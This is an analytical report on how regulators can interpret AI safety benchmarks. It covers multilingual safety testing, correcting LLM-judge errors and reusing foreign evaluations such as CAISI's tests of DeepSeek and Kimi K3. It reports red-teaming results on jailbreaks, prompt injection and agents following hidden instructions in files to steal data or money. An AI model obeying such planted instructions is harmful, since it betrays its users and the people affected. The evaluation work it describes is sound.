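Critics object that regulators can't learn from any benchmark score how likely harm is. Yu and colleagues warn that benchmark makers often present the share of failed items as if it were the probability of unsafe behaviour. A model that fails 10% of a set of hostile prompts won't necessarily cause harm in 10% of conversations, and halving its toxicity score won't necessarily halve the harm. Safety engineers in other industries set target probabilities for dangerous failures, but AI testers have no comparable figures. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) adds that no level of accuracy can establish validity in every setting.

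One option is to have experts estimate the real-world risk that a benchmark score implies. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity specialists about a criminal group that has already tricked its way into a large company and now needs working malware. Without AI, the group's chance of success was 25%, according to an earlier forecasting study. The specialists saw five Cybench tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams between seven minutes and five and a half hours. For each task, they estimated the criminals' chance of success if that task were the hardest their AI model could solve. The specialists first made their estimates alone, then discussed them together and revised them.

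The specialists estimated a 30–35% chance for the models available at the time and a 40–65% chance for a model that could solve practically all of Cybench. If nothing else about the attack changed, raising the chance from 25% to 50% would double the expected damage. A government could use such estimates to set a limit. If it were willing to accept 50% more damage from this kind of attack than at the 25% level, it would base the limit on tasks of the difficulty at which the estimated chance reaches 37.5%.

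The study is too small to support a law. Only seven experts answered every question, they had 15 minutes for each task, and they disagreed widely. The researchers also excluded two experts' answers because of a misunderstanding. The estimates cover only one step of an attack, so a government would need similar figures for the other steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) develops the approach further and notes that the nuclear industry also relies on structured expert estimates. Nuclear experts, however, can draw on decades of operating records.

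A more modest option is to use wide bands instead of exact probabilities. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a scheme that combines six levels of severity with nine of likelihood. A regulator might be able to defend the claim that a model has made an attack "likely" even if it couldn't defend a figure of 47%. But a developer whose model falls just inside a worse band will still dispute the classification.

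Yu and colleagues still see a use for scores. They combine their estimates of risk in real use with the cost of the resulting harm, which gives an illustrative loss of tens of thousands of dollars a year for a medium-sized platform. This method works best for common, moderate harms that leave plenty of data. Before the first AI-assisted attack on a country's hospitals, regulators may have no frequency to measure.

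A law can also use a score without estimating the probability of harm. Police can fine a speeding driver without calculating the chance of a crash, for example. But decades of accident records support the general link between speed and deaths, and AI scores have no similar record behind them. A score is therefore easier to justify as a trigger for closer testing or stronger security than as the sole ground for a ban. A government that wants a ban at 50% should publish its reasons for choosing that number and review them when it has new evidence about real attacks.

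## Adapting tests to other languages and local definitions of harm

Researchers write and run most safety tests in English, so a regulator in Seoul or Nairobi has to check whether a score is still valid in Korean or Kiswahili. The regulator may not need to translate every test. In the invented case, the law limits what a model can do, and criminals can write to the model in whichever language works best. The institute should therefore give its instructions in the model's strongest language, probably English, even if the hospitals' staff speak another language. The files on the imitation networks should still be in the local language, because a real attacker would have to search files in that language.

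A safeguard test should include the model's weakest language, because an attacker can use a translation program to write prompts in it. To judge whether a chatbot is safe for the public, the regulator should test it in the languages the public uses.

### Wording, meaning and norm

A translated test item can fail because the wording is wrong, the scenario is unfamiliar to local people, or local law treats the conduct differently.

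*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of translation errors in test prompts. One English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin*, which means "copy". Copying handwriting sounds innocent, so a model that refuses in English and helps in Malay may have equally good safeguards in both languages. In another prompt, the translation changed "Hello" to "Helo". The model then refused to translate the word into Spanish because "Helo" isn't English, a reason unrelated to safety.

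A translated test may also need its local details changed to make sense to people in another country. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes fraud tasks from Kenya that mention M-Pesa, a mobile payment service. The Hindi translators replaced it with Airtel Money, because a scam involving M-Pesa would make little sense to most people in India. They also replaced some mentions of IBAN, an international format for bank account numbers, with UPI, an Indian payment system. IBAN and UPI aren't exact equivalents, so the translators had to check that each task still worked.

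The norm behind a test item can also change from one country to another. One copyright prompt in the exercise that Vij and colleagues describe concerned T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. In Canada the copyright expired at the start of 2016, 50 years after Eliot's death, so a model could supply the poem there without breaking copyright law. A lawyer has to check such items, because the expected answer may be wrong even when the translation is perfect.

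Countries that share a language can also have different laws. The Cantonese prompts used the Hong Kong dialect, but the grader applied the law and customs relevant to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. A French-language question about where to buy cannabis has a lawful answer in Montreal but not in Paris. A regulator should therefore store each item's text separately from its legal label and have a local lawyer set the label for each country. It should be especially careful with items from a foreign standard. For example, China's test for generative AI covers incitement to overthrow the state, and some answers that fail it could be lawful political criticism elsewhere.

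### The Network's test in ten languages

In their second joint exercise, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as it was then called, tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The full set had 699 test items. The exercise followed a pilot in November 2024. The network (2025) published a summary in February 2025, and the full paper by Vij and colleagues followed in January 2026.

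| Harm category | Test items | Where the items came from |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 251 | Meta's CyberSecEval |
| Privacy | 148 | 100 from AILuminate, 48 from the Japanese dataset AnswerCarefully |
| Intellectual property | 100 | AILuminate |
| Violent crime | 100 | AILuminate |
| Non-violent crime | 100 | AILuminate |

The members produced more than 6,000 new prompts through a mix of human and machine translation, and native speakers checked them. Some languages got only part of the set. Translators had instructions to leave computer code, ciphers, numerals and people's names unchanged. This kept the versions consistent, but English names in Farsi or Telugu sentences made some prompts less natural.

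A third model, the LLM judge, graded each answer as acceptable or unacceptable. Staff from the participating institutes then graded the answers in the languages they knew, and their grade was used if it differed from the judge's. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The share of acceptable answers was usually slightly lower in other languages than in English, but by no more than about 10 to 15 points.

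Some categories had much larger gaps between languages than the averages show. The jailbreaking items mostly used prompt injection, which adds text meant to override a model's instructions. These attacks succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English for one model, and 33% and 23% for the other. Ninety-eight attacks succeeded in Korean but failed in English, while 29 succeeded in English but failed in Korean. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other. A regulator therefore can't assume that English is always the safest language.

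Some answers were acceptable only because the model hadn't understood the question. For example, when asked in Telugu about a man in Yokohama, one model invented a career for him as a film star. The models also often switched languages. One replied in English to more than three-quarters of the Telugu prompts, so its Telugu score mostly measured how it answers Telugu questions in English. That can still be useful to a regulator, but it is poor evidence of how the model answers in Telugu.

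The human grades weren't perfect either. Most languages had few reviewers, and the four people who reviewed Korean answers disagreed in several cases. Reviewers could also see the judge's verdict before giving their own, which may have raised their rate of agreement with it. Even so, the judge and the human reviewers disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. The rate was 5% or less in the other four languages.

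Most often, the judge had accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. It also missed some polite refusals. In Farsi, where a flat "no" can sound rude, models tended to explain first and refuse later, and the judge missed refusals unless they came at the start. In one model's answers to 400 Japanese prompts, human reviewers counted 152 refusals, and the judge found only 67 of them. Because of such mistakes, a service could fail a test under a rule like China's, which requires it to refuse at least 95% of certain questions.

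### The test of agents

The Network's third exercise, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources dates to July 2025, tested agents. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Model A was a larger, closed model, and Model B was a smaller one with published weights.

Each agent got 156 tasks per language. In some, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake identity. In others, the user made an ordinary request, but a file or website contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. A third set of tasks left out an important detail, such as which of two people with the same name should receive a private document. The agent passed if it refused the harmful request, didn't follow the hidden instruction, or handled the unclear task safely.

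The members had to translate about 1,200 tasks and about 1,000 simulated tools, such as a program for sending emails. Programmers in many countries use English names for parts of their code, so the translators changed these only where local programmers would. Any change also had to be consistent across the tasks and tools. If a task gives a customer's name in Hindi and the tool's records have it in English, the agent can't find the customer. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that such mismatches caused some tool failures.

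Both models did worse than the chat models in the second exercise, though the tasks and models were too different for an exact comparison. Model A passed between about 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and Model B between about 14% and 35%. The table gives results for four of the nine languages.

| Language | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57% | 24% |
| French | 51% | 35% |
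| Hindi | 48% | 26% |
| Farsi | 47% | 21% |

Of these four languages, English was the best for Model A but not for Model B. Each figure comes from a single run and has a margin of error of roughly 7 or 8 points either way, so ranking the languages would be unwise.

The Farsi results show why a low rate of harm can be misleading. Model B's pass rate on the data-leak tasks was 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. The reviewers concluded that this was because it was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi and at using the tools needed to carry them out, not because it was more careful. They expect models to become less safe in Farsi as the models get better at the language. Weak ability can also lower a score, because an agent failed an ordinary task if it couldn't operate a tool the task required. A single pass rate combines both effects, so a regulator should report each kind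 of task separately.

This exercise used two LLM judges and recorded their verdicts on a separate sheet from the reviewers'. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the better judge disagreed with people on about 23% of tasks on average, ranging from 15% to 36% depending on the language. The other disagreed on about 28%, ranging from 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually more lenient than people, but both were stricter in Mandarin, so a regulator can't correct for judge error by making the same adjustment in every language.

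The cybersecurity part of the exercise varied the test settings but not the language. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, for example, produced almost no extra successes. The second exercise had included Japanese and Korean versions of hacking tasks, but the Network's summary gives no scores for them. Neither publication therefore shows how much an agent's hacking ability depends on the language of its instructions.

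### What later studies add

The models in these exercises are old, so their scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. But *IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026) found that the safety of five smaller models still varied between Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi. It also warns that a low rate of harmful answers may reflect a model's weak language skills.

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used LLM judges in multilingual research or in languages with little training data. Of these, 23 compared the judge with human labels or other trusted answers in at least one language, but sometimes not in the languages where it was most needed. One team built a judge for conversations in five languages and checked it against human judgments only in English. Eight papers made no direct check, including three that graded text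 in languages with little training data. One of those three relied on a single model to grade Nepali text, citing earlier work on that model's language skills.

The review cites a study of 25 languages in which judges were often inconsistent, especially in languages with little data. Neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably helped. The review covers papers in one archive up to November 2025, so newer judges may do better. An institute would have to check its own judge to find out, and the review recommends comparing every judge with human labels in each language it will grade.

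### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge flags 10% of a chatbot's answers as unsafe in each of two languages. In language A, it catches 90% of the unsafe answers and clears 98% of the safe ones. In language B, it catches only 60% of the unsafe answers but clears 99% of the safe ones. The table shows how the same flagged rate can result from different numbers of unsafe answers.

| Per 1,000 answers | Language A | Language B |
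|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 91 | 153 |
| Unsafe and caught by the judge | 82 | 92 |
| Safe but wrongly flagged | 18 | 8 |
| Total flagged | 100 | 100 |

The true rate of unacceptable answers is 9.1% in language A and 15.3% in language B. If a law required at least 90% of answers to be acceptable, the chatbot would comply in language A but not in language B, although the judge gave it the same score in both.

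*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction that goes back to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of unsafe answers the judge catches, and specificity is the share of safe answers it clears. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula by adding the unsafe answers the judge catches to the safe ones it flags by mistake, then solving for the true rate of unsafe answers. For language B, the formula gives (0.10 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.09/0.59, or 15.3%.

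In the Japanese results reported by Vij and colleagues, reviewers found 81 unsafe answers among one model's 400 answers on privacy, crime and intellectual property. The judge caught 41 of them and raised no false alarms, so it reported an unsafe rate of 10.3% instead of 20.3%. For the other model, it caught 11 of 30, reporting 2.8% instead of 7.5%. The judge missed almost two-thirds of the second model's unsafe answers, even though it disagreed with the reviewers on the acceptability of fewer than 5% of that model's answers. An institute should therefore report how many of the unsafe answers its judge catches, as well as how often it agrees with people.

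To measure this, people have to label a random sample of answers, including ones the judge cleared. They should work without seeing the judge's verdicts.

The sample has to be fairly large. If reviewers label 330 answers in language B, they will find about 50 unsafe ones. Correcting the judge's score with those labels gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way, even if the judge has graded many thousands of other answers. The reviewers could get the same margin by counting the unsafe answers in their own sample, so with this formula the judge adds almost nothing in language B. In language A, where the judge is better, 330 labels would give a margin of about 3 points on their own and 2 points with the correction.

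The formula is useless when the judge is very weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when the denominator is small. If a judge catches 30% of unsafe answers and clears 80% of safe ones, a reported unsafe rate of 22% gives an estimated true rate of 20%, but a reported rate of 23% gives 30%. When the judge is this weak, people should grade the answers instead.

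An institute can validly reuse its labels to test the next model only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on both models. In the Japanese results, the judge caught 51% of one model's unsafe answers and 37% of the other's. The difference could be chance, because the second figure is based on only 30 answers. But applying the first model's catch rate to the second would have given a corrected rate of unsafe answers of 5.4%, still well below the reviewers' 7.5%. For a decision with legal consequences, it is safer to collect new labels for each model.

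### Adapting a benchmark step by step

An institute that wants to use a foreign benchmark could proceed as follows:

1. Translate the items, with written rules on what to leave unchanged and an agreed list of words such as "forge" whose tone matters. Bilingual staff should check every item.
2. Have local experts rewrite items that don't fit. They should change names, places and payment systems in both the task and its tools, and a lawyer should set the legal label.
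3. Add items about local harms that the original benchmark leaves out, as Kenya did when it contributed ten fraud tasks to the third exercise.
4. Run several models on both versions and look for items that behave differently in the two languages.
5. Measure the LLM judge's errors against local human labels.
6. Report each language separately, with its own margin of error.

Suppose an institute tests ten models on the English and Telugu versions of a safeguard test. On most items, one or two fewer models refuse in Telugu, but on one item, nine refuse in English and only one refuses in Telugu. Someone who knows both languages should read that item, because a translation error may have made the request seem harmless. If the translation is accurate, the item has probably exposed a real gap in the safeguards, and the institute should keep it. Deleting every item with different refusal rates in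 the two languages would remove the evidence the test was meant to collect.

The institute also needs to check whether a model fails a harmful task because of its safeguards or because it lacks the ability to do it. It can pair each harmful task with a harmless one that needs the same language skills and tools. If an agent can't forward an ordinary email in Farsi, its failure to forward a stolen password is weak evidence of good safeguards.

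Reporting each language's results separately matters because an average can hide a very high rate of unsafe answers in one language. If 5% of a chatbot's answers are unsafe in each of nine languages and 40% are unsafe in a tenth, the average across all ten is 8.5%. A rule that used the average would give speakers of the tenth language little protection.

Building a new test sometimes takes less time than adapting an old one. Suppose it takes three hours to translate and check an agent task with its tools, four more to repair it if local experts reject it, and five to write a new one. Adapting tasks then takes longer on average if the experts reject more than half of them. An institute can estimate the rejection rate by translating 30 tasks first. If the experts reject 18, adapting takes an average of 5.4 hours per task, and the institute should write its own.

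This is most likely with fraud, copyright and political speech, where both the scenario and the law vary between countries. Questions about nerve agents need much less rewriting, because the chemistry is the same everywhere. If the institute builds a new test, it should keep some of the translated items that are sound as anchors, so that it can compare its results with foreign scores.

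## Relying on results from another country

Suppose a neighbouring country's institute has already run the 100 official cyber tasks on the model in the invented case. The institute reports a success rate of 42%, below the legal limit of 50%. If the regulator accepts that score, it saves weeks of work and doesn't have to negotiate access with the developer. But the institute ran the test for its own purposes, so the regulator first has to check whether it can use the score to answer its own legal question.

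### What has to match

| Feature | What the regulator should check | How a mismatch could mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The institute tested the exact version that is going on sale | The developer improved the model after the test |
| Safeguards | They were on or off, as the law requires | The low score reflects refusals |
| Settings | Prompts, tools, time limits and internet access suit the threat in the law | The agent ran out of time on tasks it could have solved |
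| Construct | The test measured the ability the law refers to | The test measured knowledge of hacking, but the law is about attacks |
| Threshold | The task version and the way of counting successes are the same | The limit is for single attempts, but the score gives the model ten tries per task |

A foreign result can still be useful when the test conditions don't match. If the neighbour tested the model with its safeguards on, the model could probably score higher without them. A score of 42% then doesn't show that the model is within the limit, but a score of 60% would be good evidence that it is over. If the neighbour gave the agent more time than the law allows, a low score is more informative than a high one. The regulator should therefore work out whether each difference would raise or lower the score.

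The regulator also has to be able to inspect the work. At a minimum, it needs the records that evaluators should keep under the Network's guide, the result for each task, and, if an LLM judge did the scoring, the human labels used to check the judge. A summary may be enough to open an investigation but not to impose a restriction, because the developer will ask questions that the regulator can't answer from it.

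With the results for each task, the regulator can do a spot check. If the neighbour made ten attempts at every task, the regulator could pick 20 tasks at random and make ten attempts at each, which is a fifth of the attempts in a full test. If the model's chance of success is spread evenly across tasks from 0 to 100%, luck alone will rarely make the two institutes' scores on those 20 tasks differ by more than 8 percentage points. A larger difference would suggest that the setups differ. Rerunning 50 tasks would reduce the margin to about 5 points.

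### The first joint pilot

Differences of that size do occur between competent institutes. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same downloadable model, Meta's Llama-3.1 405B, in the International Network's first joint exercise. SG AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the exercise as a proof of concept. The institutes knew that two of their three public benchmarks were probably saturated, but they cared more about learning how to test together than about the scores. They used two toolkits, Moonshot and Inspect, and their experts met every week.

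On GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the US, UK and Singapore teams all showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The US and Singapore used the same eight examples, but Singapore got 89.9% while the US got 96.4%. The UK got 94.8%. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and in the limits they set on the length of its reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

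The second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer, to check whether a model makes up an answer. Its F1 score combines the share of the model's answer that is correct with the share of the correct answer that the model gives.

| Institute | Method on SQuAD2.0 | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Basic instructions, no examples | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Basic instructions, four examples | 77.5 |
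| US | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning, no examples | 82.7 |

These differences came from deliberate choices about prompts, so there was no error to correct. If a law had set a limit of 80 on this benchmark, the model would have scored above it in the US and below it in the other two countries.

The GSM8K case is more worrying for a regulator that relies on foreign results. A regulator that received only Singapore's score of 89.9% would have had no reason to question it. Singapore's own team might never have looked for a fault if two other institutes hadn't got higher scores. The spot check on 20 tasks would often have missed an error of this size, so the regulator should also read some of the transcripts.

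The third benchmark, a set of exam questions in 14 languages, contributed less to the comparison because only the US ran it.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI's work on Chinese models is probably the largest body of published foreign results that a regulator could use. Many of these models have published weights, so companies in any country can download them, and any institute can test them without asking the developer.

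NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from 30 September 2025, compares three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. CAISI tested them on 19 benchmarks, some private. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow an attacker's hidden instructions.

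Other countries could use these security results, since a bank in Brazil that builds an agent on a model strangers can hijack faces the same risk as a bank in Boston that does so. The ratio of 12 is less useful than the jailbreak rates because it doesn't give the actual risk. Twelve times a 1% chance is 12%, while 12 times a 5% chance is 60%, so a regulator would need the rates behind the ratio. Jailbreak rates matter less when criminals can download the weights and train the refusals away, so for misuse the regulator should look mainly at what the model can do.

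Other parts of the evaluation serve American policy. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate advanced Chinese models and to assess the state of international competition. CAISI therefore compared prices, tracked downloads and counted how often models repeated misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. DeepSeek's models repeated these narratives four times as often as the American ones. A European regulator worried about propaganda could reuse CAISI's questions about them, but would probably want to add some about American narratives.

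When the evaluation came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and took it as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The tests can't support that conclusion because they show weaknesses in three specific models, and American models are also foreign to most of the world.

#### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI next tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. NIST describes it as the most capable Chinese model of its time but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, from May 2026, gives much more detail about the method. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* reports results on nine benchmarks in five fields and concludes that the model was about eight months behind the best American ones. Some of the scores were:

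| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking exercises) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another programming language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |

CAISI combined the scores by estimating each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, much as NIST's GLMM does. Each extra 200 points on its scale triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

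The eight-month lag depends on the mix of benchmarks. CAISI weighted the five fields equally, although DeepSeek V4 Pro was far behind in cybersecurity and close to the leaders in mathematics. A regulator should therefore use the result for the field its law covers rather than the average. If that field is cybersecurity, the result is the least reliable in the table, because CAISI estimated the 32% from only some of the tasks.

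DeepSeek's own results put the model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI reports that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and so didn't choose them for their results. To rule out a faulty setup as the cause of low scores, it also ran the model with the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond. Any institute could copy that last check. The disagreement between DeepSeek and CAISI is a good reason not to accept a developer's selection of benchmarks. But another country can't fully verify CAISI's results, because PortBench isn't public and only a few outsiders have access to the ARC-AGI-2 set.

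The test settings also limit what a regulator can conclude. CAISI used a standard agent and capped the amount of text the model could process on each hacking task. The cap may lower the score of a model that needs more text to solve a problem, so a country with a legal limit on hacking ability should treat the 32% result as closer to a minimum than a best estimate.

#### Kimi K3

The latest of these evaluations, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), is a joint one by CAISI and UK AISI. They published it on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and before the model's weights were due. One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives a model a known software flaw and asks it to develop a complete attack. Kimi K3 achieved no full exploits, while leading American models achieved them in 20 of 41 tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3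 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

The institutes also gave Kimi K3 access to a simulated company network and had it attempt a 32-step attack. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. This shows that the attack is possible on a deliberately vulnerable network with no active defenders, but ten attempts are too few to estimate precisely how often it would succeed. The 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to about 45%.

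UK AISI had separately tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on its own cyber tasks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises the work in his newsletter, *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), and reports that the gap between open-weight and closed models had shrunk that year. This doesn't contradict CAISI, because a shrinking gap can still be several months wide. But UK AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones, while CAISI mainly compared Chinese models with American ones. A government considering rules for published weights would learn more from UK AISI's comparison, since weights are equally easy to download wherever the developer is.

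#### Critics and defenders

In September 2026, a Chinese website republished a translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The report recommends that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment of every major Chinese release within 72 hours, covering jailbreaks and agent hijacking, and coordinate a response with allies. In the introduction to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), the Chinese editors object that the report starts from American interests and that such security threats end up being used as arguments for holding China back.

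Their objection to the think tank's report also applies in part to CAISI, whose mandate singles out Chinese models. But a biased choice of subject doesn't make the measurements wrong. CAISI disclosed many of its settings, other institutes can download the models, and British participation makes the Kimi K3 results harder to dismiss as American advocacy. The 72-hour deadline seems unwise, because two well-staffed institutes took seven days to assess one field and still called their assessment preliminary. Three days would leave even less time for elicitation, and allies might then act on scores that are too low.

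### Who can repeat a joint test

A country that takes part in a joint test learns more than it would from reading someone else's report, but it may not be able to repeat the test afterwards. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 African evaluation projects and the role of every member institute in the Network's three joint exercises. It distinguishes four configurations, based on who designs a test and who controls its infrastructure, meaning the computing power, model access, data, tools and funding.

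| | Controls the infrastructure, at least in part | Doesn't control the infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Leads the design | Constrained independence | Dependent innovation |
| Doesn't lead the design | Execution without design | Extractive collaboration |

Sunbird AI, a Ugandan group, tested speech recognition with its own grant. This was constrained independence, because only money limited what it could do. AfroBench designed a benchmark for 64 African languages but ran it on temporary credits from Google and OpenAI, which made it dependent innovation. Execution without design appeared only in the joint exercises. The EU AI Office, the one member with direct power to fine providers of general-purpose models, ran cyber tests in the third exercise, but there is no record that it helped design them.

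Kenya's role in both later exercises counts as extractive collaboration. In the second, its staff graded answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language, while Singapore ran all the main tests on its own platform. In the third, Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing and the tools they needed, but Singapore ran them and supplied the grading instructions. Of the four non-lead institutes that contributed substantially to the third exercise's design, only Kenya had no record of running a model.

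In every exercise, the lead institutes also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Canada has no recorded model runs either, so wealth doesn't fully explain this division of work. The LLM judges made many errors in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute belonged to the Network, and Kenya had no control over the judges, so the people most likely to notice the errors were poorly placed to fix them. Adan and colleagues don't claim that the division of work caused the errors.

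The study relies entirely on published documents, which may describe the lead institutes' work more fully than anyone else's, so "none recorded" doesn't mean that Kenya ran nothing. The documents also can't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models or were happy to specialise. The researchers acknowledge that infrastructure and independence are linked partly by definition, because they count the ability to repeat a test as part of independence. "Extractive" seems a harsh word for an exercise that credited Kenyan staff as co-authors and covered fraud risks they had chosen. The researchers plan interviews, which could settle some of these points.

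A Kenyan regulator might want to know whether a new version of the larger model from the third exercise still helps with mobile-payment scams. Kenya has its ten tasks, but it also needs access to the model, computers to run the agent, the simulated tools, the judges' exact prompts and someone to keep all of it working. To compare the new score with the old one, it needs Singapore's settings and logs as well. Without these resources, Kenya would have to ask Singapore to run the test again, and Singapore might have other priorities.

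Adan and colleagues propose that every participant in a joint test should lead the testing and scoring for at least one category of harm, and have its own access to the models and computing power. They also propose that the terms of access should be in writing and last several years, and that participants should be free to publish separately and reuse what they helped build. These conditions would make joint tests slower and more expensive, but a regulator that expects to rely on the results should at least insist on the right to reuse the material.

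### Secrecy and politics

Some results never reach foreign regulators. The American benchmarking process for cyber capabilities is classified, and the government has refused to hand over key documents about its framework, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. An ally that learned a model was above the secret threshold would have good reason to start its own tests, but it couldn't show a court which tasks the model had solved.

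Political decisions can also stop the publication of unclassified work. In June 2026, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the executive order on classified benchmarking, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The sources also said that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and that OpenAI had argued for preserving the centre's role. CAISI continued to test models internally.

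There is no sign that the government has lifted the halt. The halt wasn't total, since the Kimi K3 assessment appeared about six weeks after it began, but nobody seems to have explained the exception. Congress started asking about the missing reports in August. On 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

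Some secrecy is reasonable because a detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help criminals. But the halt applied to model assessments in general, and CAISI had been publishing scores without attack instructions. Other countries therefore shouldn't rely on a foreign institute as their only source of results. Transformer reports that CAISI and UK AISI have a memorandum on sharing research and model testing. The UK may therefore still see results that other countries don't, although political changes could undermine an informal promise to share.

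### Ways to make results easier to share

Shared protocols are the easiest remedy. After the 2024 pilot, the institutes discussed registering experiments in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results. According to AISI, members of the Network have since agreed that evaluators should describe each evaluation separately and in enough detail for others to repeat it. They also support report templates but disagree on how flexible these should be. A template with a few compulsory fields would be enough for a regulator if it covered the features in the table at the start of this section. A protocol could have prevented the GSM8K discrepancy, but it would have prevented the SQuAD2.0 one only if it had specified how much effort to put into the prompts.

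Exchanging test items lets another country run the test itself, but every copy increases the risk of a leak. If each of ten institutes has a 2% chance of leaking a secret test set in a given year, there is about an 18% chance that at least one will. Institutes could reduce the damage by exchanging only half of a set and keeping the other half to check for contamination.

A regulator could use proficiency rounds to judge how far to trust each institute's work. An institute that runs multiple-choice tests well may still be poor at testing agents, so each institute should get a separate grade for each kind of test.

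Pooled computing power would help countries such as Kenya, whose institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but no publicly documented computing power of its own. Several governments could jointly pay for a cluster that any member can book. The host country could still cut a member off, so members would need written guarantees of access. A cluster also wouldn't help them test a closed model if its developer refuses access.

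#### Mutual recognition

Governments have gone further in accepting each other's product tests. Since 1981, members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) have accepted each other's safety data on chemicals if the laboratory followed agreed test guidelines and the OECD's rules on good laboratory practice. Each government still decides whether to allow the chemical. Under a 1998 agreement between the EU and the US, an approved American laboratory can check telecoms equipment against EU rules, so the manufacturer doesn't have to repeat the test in Europe.

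Under both arrangements, the importing country accepts the test result but sets its own rule. That would suit AI, because two countries could accept the same score of 46% and apply different limits to it. But the chemical agreement depends on detailed test methods that change slowly and on government inspectors who visit laboratories. AI safety testing has draft guidance and, so far, little accreditation to support a similar agreement.

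Mutual recognition could also encourage developers to look for a lenient institute. Submitting a borderline model to ten institutes would give it as many chances of a lucky pass as submitting it ten times to the same institute. An agreement would have to require developers to disclose every test in every participating country, including those the model failed.

A narrow agreement on capability tests of models with published weights would be a sensible start. Every member could download the same version and check a surprising score, so they wouldn't have to take much on trust. Tests of safeguards would be harder to include because laws differ on what a model should refuse. A country should also keep the right to run spot checks and to reject a result if another institute won't share its logs.

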